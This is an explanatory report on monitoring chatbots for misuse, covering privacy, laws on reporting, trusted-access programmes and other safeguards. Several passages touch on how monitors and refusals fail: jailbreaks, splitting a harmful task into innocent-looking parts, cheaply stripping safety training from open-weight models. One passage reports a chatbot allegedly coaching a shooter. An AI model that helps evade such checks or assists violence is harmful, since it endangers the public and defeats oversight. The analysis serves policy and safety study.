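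Conversations with chatbots can also be extremely intimate. A web search shows what someone wanted to find, while a long conversation may include the reasons, along with a diagnosis, a spouse's name and things the person has told nobody else. The woman Florida deputies arrested over her messages to Claude reportedly told them she used AI like a diary. Because people expect nobody to read their diaries, they write things in them that they would never do.

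The most serious worry is that a provider, or someone with power over it, will use the monitor for a new purpose. Developers like monitors that apply a written policy because they can cover a new threat by editing the text, but they could just as easily add criticism of the government or attempts to organise a union. Encryption would not prevent this, because software that can report "biological weapons, high severity" without revealing the prompt can report political dissent in the same way. A government could use those reports to compile a list of dissidents without seeing the transcripts.

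Others can find new uses for stored conversations too. In *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some users had erased. A provider that sincerely promises to delete data after 30 days may therefore have to break that promise. OpenAI said that customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never kept their data.

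Defenders of monitoring can reply that privacy must be weighed against the safety of potential victims. The people whom a biological weapon would kill have not consented to the risk, and a monitor that stops the attacker would save their lives. This argument is strong for a few catastrophic kinds of misuse but much weaker for spam or offensive jokes, so it supports a short, public list of what the monitor looks for. The comparison of the two companies' policies criticised both for not disclosing their criteria.

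Software does most of the reading. In a shadow test, Anthropic's production system flagged about one exchange in 2,000, so staff who read only flagged exchanges would not see the rest. That should reassure people who fear embarrassment, but it is less reassuring for people who fear losing their account or being visited by the police, because an automated flag can start either process.

Attestation partly addresses the worry that monitoring will be extended to new purposes. If the fingerprint covers the monitor's written policy as well as its code, the provider can't secretly add a category, because the fingerprint would change. An auditor could then refuse to approve a version that looked for political opinions. This works only if the provider agrees to such checks and customers can leave when an auditor objects. It would also fail if a law compelled the provider to add the category.

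These replies are most persuasive for the businesses that can get the new protections. OpenAI does not offer zero data retention on ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic's June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use its Mythos-class models. People who use a chatbot as a diary are mostly on plans like these, so the most intimate conversations have the weakest protection.

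### Can a provider correct a false flag without seeing the content?

If a provider cannot see a conversation, it can correct a false positive only if the customer shares the conversation or the provider takes the customer's word. When OpenAI previewed its system, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that the company had given few details about how it would handle false positives.

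In Gogia's summary of OpenAI's design, the vendor holds the alert and the customer holds the case. This moves the work of investigating to the customer. Suppose a bank gets 40 alerts a day, 15% of them correct, and each takes half an hour to check. Its staff would spend 20 hours a day on alerts, 17 of them on false ones.

For some threats, the customer is the best reviewer. If a thief has stolen a bank's credentials or an employee is planning an attack, the bank wants to know, and its staff can find out who sent the request and why, whereas Anthropic's reviewers would often have to guess. The customer's judgment is much less reliable if the customer is the attacker. A front company could dismiss every alert as a false alarm, and the provider would have no transcript to check.

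The provider could suspend an account after repeated alerts, but an innocent customer might be able to clear itself only by revealing confidential material. A law firm, for example, may have no right to share a client's documents. An independent reviewer with permission to see such material could help, as could a second, more accurate monitor inside the customer's own storage, though both would be more complicated than having the provider's staff read the conversation.

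The monitor is also harder to improve if staff can't read the conversations. If customers report that 90 of 100 alerts were false, Anthropic learns that its threshold may be too low but not which phrases triggered the false alerts. It has also promised not to train its classifiers on the data. It would have to guess the cause and test the guess on synthetic examples, or ask customers to volunteer some real ones.

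OpenAI makes one exception to all these arrangements, because it is legally required to report child sexual abuse material. It scans uploaded images for such material with a classifier and keeps any flagged image for manual review, even for customers with zero data retention or Private Retention. This review lets OpenAI correct a mistake before it reports an innocent customer. But if a hospital with zero data retention uploaded a clinical photograph of a child and the classifier wrongly flagged it, OpenAI's staff would see the photograph.

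## How can governments use or require monitoring?

Governments can require companies to monitor for misuse, and they can also check that the monitors work, receive reports from the companies, or run monitors themselves. American and European laws on advanced AI mainly require companies to manage and report catastrophic risks, and they cover little of the misuse that monitors find every day. China requires providers to act on and report any illegal use they discover.

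### Laws that require monitoring

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law specifically about the safety of the most advanced models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law doesn't require developers to screen prompts, but if a developer promises in its framework to run classifiers against biological weapons and then doesn't, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

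SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. Help with weapons is clearly misuse, but the definition may not cover a hacker who closely supervises a model during a cyberattack, even though cybersecurity is one of the main things OpenAI and Anthropic monitor.

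New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the act uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as SB 53, but exempts academic institutions and covers only models developed, deployed or operated in New York. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and largely follows the RAISE Act and SB 53, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.

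The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, gives them a recognised way to show compliance. The code names four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. Users could deliberately cause any of the first three. The code lists monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs among the possible safeguards, so a company that signs it has a reason to monitor but can argue that other measures are enough.

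China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023) apply to services offered to the public. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers a user engaging in illegal activity must warn the user, or restrict, suspend or end the service. The provider must also keep records and report the activity to the authorities. These duties begin only when the provider discovers the activity, but the national standard with its library of at least 10,000 keywords directs providers to look for it.

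Canada and California have considered a narrower duty, to detect users in crisis. Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. If a user expresses an intention to commit suicide or seriously injure someone, the bill would require the chatbot to interrupt the conversation at once and refer the user to a service where they can talk to a person. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) says this is almost certainly a direct response to the shooting.

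According to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*, the bill would not require companies to search proactively for harmful content. But in practice, a chatbot can interrupt a crisis only if software has scanned the conversation and detected one.

A California bill would have explicitly required monitoring. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) describes the April version, under which operators of companion chatbots would need a system that detects "credible crisis expressions" from context and not from keywords alone. The bill defined companion chatbots broadly enough to include ChatGPT. After one such expression, the user would get a warning and the number of a crisis line. After another within 72 hours, the chatbot would stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. The moderator could notify the authorities but would not have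 to.

Requiring two expressions would filter out many random errors. It would do much less for a novelist working on a murder scene, because a monitor that misclassifies one draft will probably misclassify the next.

### Testing and auditing the monitors

A law that requires monitoring achieves little if nobody checks whether the monitors work. Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in 2028. Cooley (2026) describes them as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. The law also covers auditors' access and the publication of results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

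In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a company has kept its own promises. If the company promises "robust classifiers" in its framework but sets no target for recall, the auditor can confirm that the classifiers are running but has little basis for objecting if they miss 40% of harmful requests. Even so, this sort of audit could have uncovered the roughly 11-month gap in Anthropic's monitoring of contractors.

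The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, also includes audits. (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.) The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the process.

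The accord mostly concerns the companies' own models. The text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) commits the companies to monitor "the capabilities and alignment" of their models and to prevent the models from hacking other systems. It doesn't mention users who ask for harmful help. But the auditor must assess whether "controls, monitoring, and detection" work as intended, and a company could reasonably include its misuse classifiers in that assessment.

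Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also names no common auditor or testing method. One company's audit could therefore be much easier than another's, although the six companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

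The Frontier Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would partly address this problem. It would let a new Commerce Department official license the organisations that assess AI companies and how they respond to detected risks, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Governments can also test models and their safeguards themselves, as the UK AI Security Institute does. A US executive order of June 2026 lets federal agencies vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, but companies can decline (Newsday (2026)). In September, a coalition complained in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) that the framework for these reviews was confidential. The government has good reason to conceal anything that would help attackers evade a monitor, but less reason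 to conceal who does the testing, what they test for, and what happens when a model fails.

| Law or agreement | Status in December 2026 | Misuse by users that it covers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Misuse that could cause a catastrophe, mainly help with weapons of mass destruction |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar to California, with outside audits |
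| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Help with weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation |
| White House accord | Voluntary | None explicitly |
| China's 2023 rules | In force | Any illegal use that the provider discovers |
| Canada's Bill C-34 | Before Parliament | Expressed intentions to harm oneself or others |

### Reports about incidents

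The three state laws also require companies to report "critical safety incidents". California allows 15 days. New York allows 72 hours from when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. Illinois also allows 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Those 24-hour reports go to the police or another public safety authority. According to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft, later violations in Illinois can cost up to $3 million each.

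These reports cover failures of AI systems, not suspicious users. According to IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher, New York's form has fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. It has no field for a user's name or conversation.

Most of what monitors flag would never qualify as a critical safety incident under California's SB 53. For misuse, the term generally applies only when a catastrophic risk has already caused harm. If a monitor blocks 50 requests for help with a nerve agent, the company has no duty under SB 53 to report the person who sent them. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would not have qualified even after it happened, because the attacker used guns and fewer than 50 people were killed or injured.

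Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, comes closer to requiring companies to report dangerous users. Article 18 requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they learn of information that suggests a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Whether a chatbot provider counts as a hosting service is unsettled. Article 8 forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor, so companies don't have to look for the information they must report.

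### The duty to report child abuse material

The closest existing US model for mandatory reporting is the law on child sexual abuse material. Online providers that learn of an apparent violation must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit organisation that passes reports to the police. The largest providers can be fined up to $850,000 the first time they deliberately fail to report and up to $1 million for each later failure. As in the EU, the law states that providers do not have to monitor users or search for the material.

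This works partly because the images are illegal regardless of why someone has them. Investigators can also give companies the digital fingerprints of known images, and a match is strong evidence of a crime. A reviewer usually doesn't have to predict what the user will do.

Suspicious text is much harder to define. "I'm going to kill him tonight" could be a confession, a line of dialogue or a complaint about a flatmate, and typing it is usually legal. A law on threats would have to specify how likely and how soon the violence must be, whether the user must name a victim, and how to treat fiction. OpenAI changed its answers to some of these questions within a year.

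Even reports about images can be wrong. *The New York Times* reported in 2022 that a father in San Francisco had photographed his toddler's infected groin for a doctor. Google's system flagged the photographs, and Google reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account. The photographs were new, so Google could not match them to known images, and its staff had to judge what they showed. Nearly every case involving threats in text would require this kind of judgement.

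The volume of reports is also a problem. The national centre received about 36 million in 2023. In *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues found that police struggled to identify the reports most likely to lead them to a child in danger, partly because many lacked important details.

### Proposals since Tumbler Ridge

British Columbia wants a similar duty for threats of violence. In Global News' *B.C. calls social media ban for kids ‘promising’* (2026), its attorney general said that Bill C-34 fell short of the province's request for a clear national threshold for reporting such threats. The federal minister, Marc Miller, replied that a duty to inform the authorities was "a different step". He argued that OpenAI already had a protocol for reporting threats and had made "an egregious human error".

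Miller's reply doesn't fit OpenAI's account that the case fell below its threshold. If OpenAI's account is right, the problem was the threshold, and a law could have set a different one.

Bill C-34 would instead make companies disclose their thresholds for reporting people who intend to harm themselves or others, and publish safety plans with evidence that their measures work, according to Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada introduces legislation* (2026). Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, favours this approach. He argues that a duty to report every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police, while a secret threshold leaves the public unable to tell if the system works. Disclosure would let people criticise a bad threshold but would not force the company to change it.

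After a magazine reported that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge attacker, British Columbia also asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies more clearly accountable. Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* reports that the Canadian AI Safety Institute is reviewing OpenAI's practices.

In Florida, Attorney General James Uthmeier wants criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots contribute to crimes. He cites the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025, who allegedly asked ChatGPT when the campus was busiest, how Florida punishes school shooters, and how many victims it takes to attract media attention. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) reports that Uthmeier thinks these questions should have triggered an alert to the police. His proposed law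 had not been drafted as of September.

A criminology student could ask any one of these questions, but together they are much more alarming. The greater difficulty is timing, because the man reportedly asked them in the hours and minutes before the attack. For monitoring to help, a monitor would have had to connect the questions, a reviewer would have had to read the flag almost at once, and the police would have had to find him on a large campus. A duty to report within 24 hours would have been too slow to help.

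Other proposals are less demanding. A Colorado bill introduced in February 2026 would require companies to tell the attorney general how often their chatbots flag suicidal or self-harming behaviour, without naming anyone (The Colorado Sun's *AI chatbots operating in Colorado would have to take steps* (2026)). Associated Press' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that on 3 December a coalition of state and local prosecutors urged companies to expand their safeguards.

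### What happened when banks had to report suspicion

Banks have had to report suspicious transactions for decades. A US bank must generally file a report within 30 days if it suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves criminal money or has no apparent lawful purpose. It must not tell the customer about the report. The law protects the bank from lawsuits over the report, but regulators can fine it heavily for failing to file one.

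Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, studied 19 banks in *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018) and found that law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4% of their reports. Europol's *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) found that European authorities further investigated about 10% of the reports they received.

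The reports that drew no follow-up may still have been useful, because investigators can search them without contacting the bank. The banks' trade group also has an interest in showing that the rules are wasteful. In a 2020 survey by the US Government Accountability Office, more than 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies said they had used reports filed under the bank secrecy law in investigations. Still, only a small share of reports leads to prompt action, and the system mostly produces a huge database for later searches. That may be tolerable for money laundering, but a warning about a shooting is of little use if nobody reads it until after the attack.

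In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2007), the economist Előd Takáts explains why banks report too much. If regulators punish missed cases severely, banks protect themselves by reporting nearly everything, and investigators can no longer tell which reports matter. A simple version of this reasoning applies to AI companies. Suppose a company reports a user whenever:

q × L > c + (1 − q) × W

- q is the chance that the user is dangerous.
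- L is the penalty for failing to report a dangerous user.
- c is the cost of making a report.
- W is what the company must pay if it reports a harmless user.

If L is $1 million, c is $50 and W is zero, the company reports anyone with more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being dangerous. If it also had to pay $10,000 for each harmless person it reported, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 100. Lawmakers could get a similar effect by setting smaller penalties for missed cases or by penalising only deliberate failures to report, as the child abuse law does.

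If companies had to pay for every mistaken report, they might withhold reports they ought to make. It would also be unfair to punish a company for a reasonable report about someone who turned out to be harmless. It would probably work better to penalize only careless reports and have the police tell companies which reports were useful.

In The AZB's *AI Chatbot Crime Confessions Raise Questions Over Privacy and Legal Responsibility*, the law professor Robert Diab thinks developers could help prevent violence by notifying the police. But he warns that reporting every suspicious message would overwhelm human reviewers with false alarms. The legal scholar Matthew Trail cautions against using chatbots to predict crimes at all, and questions whether companies should collect more personal data to improve their predictions.

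### When a company searches for the state

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government and by people acting on its behalf, but not searches that a company does for its own reasons. Courts have usually treated companies' scans for child abuse images as private searches. That view is easier to defend because federal law doesn't require companies to scan.

A law that ordered providers to read every prompt for signs of crime could make some dangerous users harder to convict. A defendant could argue that the provider had become an agent of the state and had searched millions of people without a warrant or any reason to suspect them. If a court agreed, it could exclude the conversation from the trial, and perhaps any evidence that police found because of it.

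Supporters of required monitoring can cite *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). The Supreme Court held that drug tests by private railways under federal rules counted as government searches, but allowed them without warrants because of the danger to the public. Monitoring limited to mass-casualty weapons might qualify for similar treatment. A general search for crime probably would not, since the railway tests were meant to prevent accidents, not to gather evidence for prosecutions.

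Governments can also cite court rulings on bank records. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that customers have no constitutionally protected privacy interest in their banks' records. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it refused to extend that reasoning to the location history held by phone companies, which reveals so much about a person's life. Conversations with a chatbot can reveal even more, so the bank rulings are a weak precedent for reading them.

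Whether a company's staff review flagged material can also affect whether investigators need a warrant to view it. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched a user's files to known abuse images, but no employee had looked at the user's files before an investigator opened them without a warrant. A federal appeals court held that the investigator had violated the Fourth Amendment. Other appeals courts have ruled differently in similar cases. If the *Wilson* approach applied to chatbots, investigators would be less likely to need a warrant to read a reported conversation if the provider's staff had already read it. They would be more likely to need one under encrypted monitoring, which prevents staff from reading conversations.

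### Reporting and political surveillance

Whether a duty to report illegal use is fair depends on what the law makes illegal. Chinese law prohibits inciting subversion of state power, so Article 14 can cover someone who uses a chatbot to write a pamphlet against the government as well as someone who uses it for fraud.

This danger existed before chatbots. In 2004 the Chinese journalist Shi Tao used a Yahoo email account to send a foreign website the government's instructions on covering the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. Yahoo gave the authorities information about the account when they asked for it, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. A duty like Article 14 would require a provider to report such information without being asked.

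A democracy could require monitoring only for a short list of violent crimes, but later governments can lengthen the list. They can also apply the requirement selectively, for example by treating angry messages from one political movement as threats and those from another as jokes. Chatbot companies need government contracts and permits, so they have a reason to cooperate.

Even without a reporting law, companies already report users under thresholds they write themselves, and US law lets communications providers disclose messages when they believe in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. A law could restrict these reports as well as require some of them. It could ban disclosure below a set level of danger, require companies to include the chatbot's replies, set a date for the police to delete reports about harmless people, and make both the companies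 and the police publish statistics. A law that only required reports would bring the risks of state involvement without these protections.

### Monitors that the state helps to run

Governments sometimes know things that a company needs to build a good monitor. The US National Nuclear Security Administration knows which questions about nuclear technology are most worrying, but much of that knowledge is secret. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025) describes how the agency gave the company a list of risk indicators, which the two used to develop a classifier. The classifier sorted conversations with 96% accuracy in early tests on synthetic examples, and Anthropic then used it on real traffic. The agency did not run the monitor or receive users' conversations.

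The best argument for a state-run monitor is that an agency with traffic from every provider could detect a harmful task split across several of them. But the agency would also hold a record of what most of the population asks AI models, and a hostile government or a hacker could do enormous damage with it. None of the American or European laws in the table gives an agency this kind of access. Providers could get part of the benefit by sharing information only about accounts they have already banned, but that would not catch a plan whose parts all look innocent.

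### Who monitors the government?

Governments also use AI models, and they can do more harm with them than almost any private customer. Anthropic sought assurances from the Pentagon that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a federal appeals court had voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, and that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a California court had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional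 retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

A promise not to use a model for surveillance is of little use if nobody can check whether it is kept. Anthropic stated in a court filing in March that it could not access the prompts that military users enter into Claude, so even if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions, the company would have had to rely largely on the military's word or on leaks to discover a violation.

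OpenAI tried to solve this problem in its own contract. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the military would use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, where OpenAI would run its own classifiers, and that employees with security clearances would be involved. This is better than a promise alone. But surveillance can consist of thousands of ordinary requests to summarise one person's records, and a classifier that judges each request separately would probably miss the pattern. After what happened to Anthropic, a contractor also has a strong financial reason not to accuse the Pentagon of anything.

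The government has a legitimate objection to monitoring that can block answers. If a monitor wrongly blocked an answer during a military operation, people could die. Voters also did not choose OpenAI or Anthropic to decide which operations may go ahead. A monitor that only records and reports suspicious use would avoid most of the danger.

The reports could go to an inspector general, a court or a congressional committee, which can hold the necessary clearances and, unlike a contractor, have a public duty to investigate. In the encrypted systems that businesses use, alerts go to the customer's own security team. If an agency adopted such a system unchanged, the people who ordered the surveillance that triggered an alert could also decide whether it was a false alarm.

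## How does monitoring compare with other ways to limit misuse?

Monitoring can detect misuse by anyone who uses a provider's model, but it often can't identify them, and it doesn't work on a model that someone runs on their own computer. Other measures fill some of these gaps but have other limitations.

| Measure | What it can observe | What it stops | Who bears the cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
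| Monitoring | Prompts, answers, actions and account history | Misuse that the monitor recognises, even by approved users | The provider, and harmless users it flags | Jailbreaks, decomposition, and models that run elsewhere |
| Refusal training | The current conversation | Requests that the model recognises as harmful | The developer, and users the model wrongly refuses | Jailbreaks, and further training by anyone who has the model's files |
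| Removing dangerous training data | Documents, before training starts | Help that depends on knowledge the model never learned | The developer, and scientists who need that knowledge | Users can supply the missing material |
| Identity checks and trusted access | Identity, employer and stated purpose | Anonymous access to dual-use help | Applicants, and legitimate users who can't qualify | Stolen accounts, insiders and false documents |
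| Limited release | Which customers have access | Use by everyone else | Legitimate users left out | Theft of the model, or a similar model from a competitor |
| Checks on customers of computing power | Identity, number of chips and hours of use | Large training runs by customers who fail the checks | Cloud companies and their customers | Running a finished model takes few chips |
| Screening of DNA orders | The DNA sequence and the customer | Orders for recognised dangerous sequences | DNA companies and their customers | Disguised sequences, and companies that don't screen |

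### Refusals and missing knowledge

Refusal training needs no extra system while the model runs, and it has improved quickly. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of jailbreaks written by other AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% of the severe biology requests, and GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, refused 98.2%. In cybersecurity, the refusal rate rose from 59.0% to 91.5%.

The jailbreaks were designed to work on earlier models, so the comparison exaggerates the progress. But half of them came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise one attacker's style.

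After a model refuses a request, the user can keep trying unless a monitor links the attempts and the provider restricts the account.

Developers can also remove dangerous documents from the training data, so the model never learns what they contain. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), more than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data used to train AI systems.

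O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained language models from scratch, some without documents relevant to biological threats. The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated tasks. They also largely resisted attempts to teach them the missing material, even after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of it. But they could use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt, for example in results from a search tool.

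Filtering training data suits biology better than cybersecurity. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general model, but a model that can find and repair security holes already has much of the skill needed to exploit them.

Filtering also makes trusted access harder, since a provider can't give vetted scientists access to knowledge that the model doesn't have. The provider would need a second, unfiltered model for them. With monitoring, one model can serve both vetted scientists and other users.

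### Trusted access for cybersecurity

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. It initially had automated identity checks for individuals and a limited arrangement for organisations. It now has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking security patches. Daybreak Red also covers penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) and developing exploits.

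To apply for Blue, an individual must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and protect the account with a physical security key. OpenAI accepts applications for Red only from organisations. It asks applicants about their security expertise and planned work, and approval isn't automatic.

The most capable specialised models have stricter conditions. Users of GPT-5.6 Cyber must sign legal statements that their use is authorised, according to Business Today's *OpenAI makes GPT 5.6 cyber less restricted for trusted cybersecurity researchers*. GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, requires separate approval, and by default software can reach it only from approved network addresses, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

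Blue makes a large difference to some tasks and almost none to others. In OpenAI's tests, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate from 5% to 90% on proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to test flaws, and from 8% to 66% on simulated attacks.

OpenAI also tested more advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that Sol completed 1.5% of these for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which only Red customers can use, completed 95%.

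Approved defenders don't always get these benefits on the newest models. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with Blue access and found similarly large gains, but in late November only Red customers could generally get reduced refusals on Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Most Blue members therefore had to choose between the strongest model and one that would refuse less of their work. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI is letting more organisations and researchers test Astra through Blue.

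### What an identity check adds

Evidence about users' identities helps most when attackers and legitimate users send identical requests. Suppose 10,000 people ask for the same exploit and 200 of them are attackers. A monitor that checks only the text must either block the 9,800 legitimate users or let the 200 attackers through.

Now suppose an identity check approves 90% of the legitimate users and 1% of the attackers.

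- The approved group contains 8,820 legitimate users and 2 attackers, so about 1 in 4,400 is an attacker.
- The other group contains 980 legitimate users and 198 attackers, so about 1 in 6 is an attacker.

The provider can now help the first group and block the second. It still blocks 980 people who did nothing wrong, who may have failed the check because they are students or work without an employer who can vouch for them. The check helps only if attackers find it harder to pass than legitimate users do. If it also approved 90% of attackers, they would make up 2% of both groups, and the provider could not use the result to decide whom to block.

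Gold (2026), in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, reports that in April OpenAI opened its cyber programme to vetted government bodies at every level, including local offices. Local governments may have few security specialists to defend their computer systems, so a programme only for large companies would leave out some of the organisations that most need help.

### Trusted access for biology

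OpenAI's biology programme is only for organisations. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires each organisation to prove its identity and show that the proposed research fits its mission. Approved uses can include developing vaccines and diagnostics, public health work and supervised teaching.

Approval unlocks some higher-risk answers from OpenAI's general models, which could include the kind of laboratory troubleshooting that it blocks for the public.

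OpenAI trained a separate life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, for tasks such as interpreting DNA sequences and planning experiments. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), only qualified US businesses could use it at first, but eligible organisations worldwide have had access since September. These organisations must do research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users.

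Several of the biology programme's terms are aimed at insiders. An organisation must review who has access, name someone responsible for insider threats, and give staff a way to report misconduct. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI can suspend access at its discretion.

These precautions are sensible because a dangerous person can have excellent credentials. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. He died before trial, but someone in his position could probably pass any check of identity, employer and expertise.

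### Why monitoring continues after approval

An identity check happens before the user gets access, so it can't detect what happens later, such as a thief taking over the account or an approved tester attacking a system without permission. OpenAI includes both dangers in its threat model for Astra. OpenAI's access programmes remove some blocks but keep the monitoring and still forbid the most dangerous kinds of help.

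Approving users changes what the monitor should look for. A request for an exploit may be enough reason to block it when the user is unknown, but when an approved professional tester asks, the monitor should check whether they have permission to attack that target. The safeguards for GPT-6 Cyber include protection against stolen credentials and monitoring for actions beyond the user's authorisation, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). This monitoring is only as reliable as the provider's information about what the user is allowed to attack, which may come from the user.

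OpenAI also forbids customers from passing Daybreak access on to their own clients or building it into products for outsiders. If a security company could do either, OpenAI would have checked the company but not the people asking for exploits.

Better monitoring can make a provider more willing to grant access. In April, OpenAI warned that it might limit its permissive cyber models for customers with zero data retention. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) explains that the problem was greatest on other companies' platforms, where OpenAI knew less about the user and the purpose of a request. By November, customers with zero data retention could use the more powerful GPT-6 Cyber, but generally only with Private Safety Processing, which let OpenAI still look for misuse.

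### Limited release

A company can also withhold a model from nearly everyone. Anthropic did this in April with Mythos, which it offered only through a small consortium called Project Glasswing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security holes. OpenAI was more willing to widen access. Its head of national security policy told CNN that the company should not be the "sole determinants of who gets access to our tools".

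Withholding a model is simple and doesn't depend on judging millions of requests correctly, but it keeps the model from people who would use it well. A security specialist quoted by Infosecurity Magazine says staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, could not use the leading models while responding to an attack on their systems.

Restricting access to a model can do a lot of harm because it can keep defenders from finding and fixing flaws before attackers use them. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious new flaws in the Firefox browser and to build working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, the software at the core of many servers. A few well-chosen users can therefore protect many people if they work on widely used software. But they can't check the private systems of every hospital and water company, so the case for wider access remains strong.

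### The gap left by open-weight models

Monitoring works only under structured access, where the model stays on the provider's computers. With an open-weight model, no provider receives the prompts, and nobody can suspend the user's account or withdraw their copy of the model.

Refusals provide little protection once a model's weights are public. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues reported that they removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities. Researchers have since developed training methods meant to survive such tampering, but in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues found that small changes to an attack could defeat protections that had looked durable in their developers' tests.

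Removing dangerous training data currently looks more promising, because an attacker has to teach the model something new instead of reversing its refusals. But the models in *Deep Ignorance* had only 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the strongest open-weight models. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge. The developer would also have to choose to filter the data.

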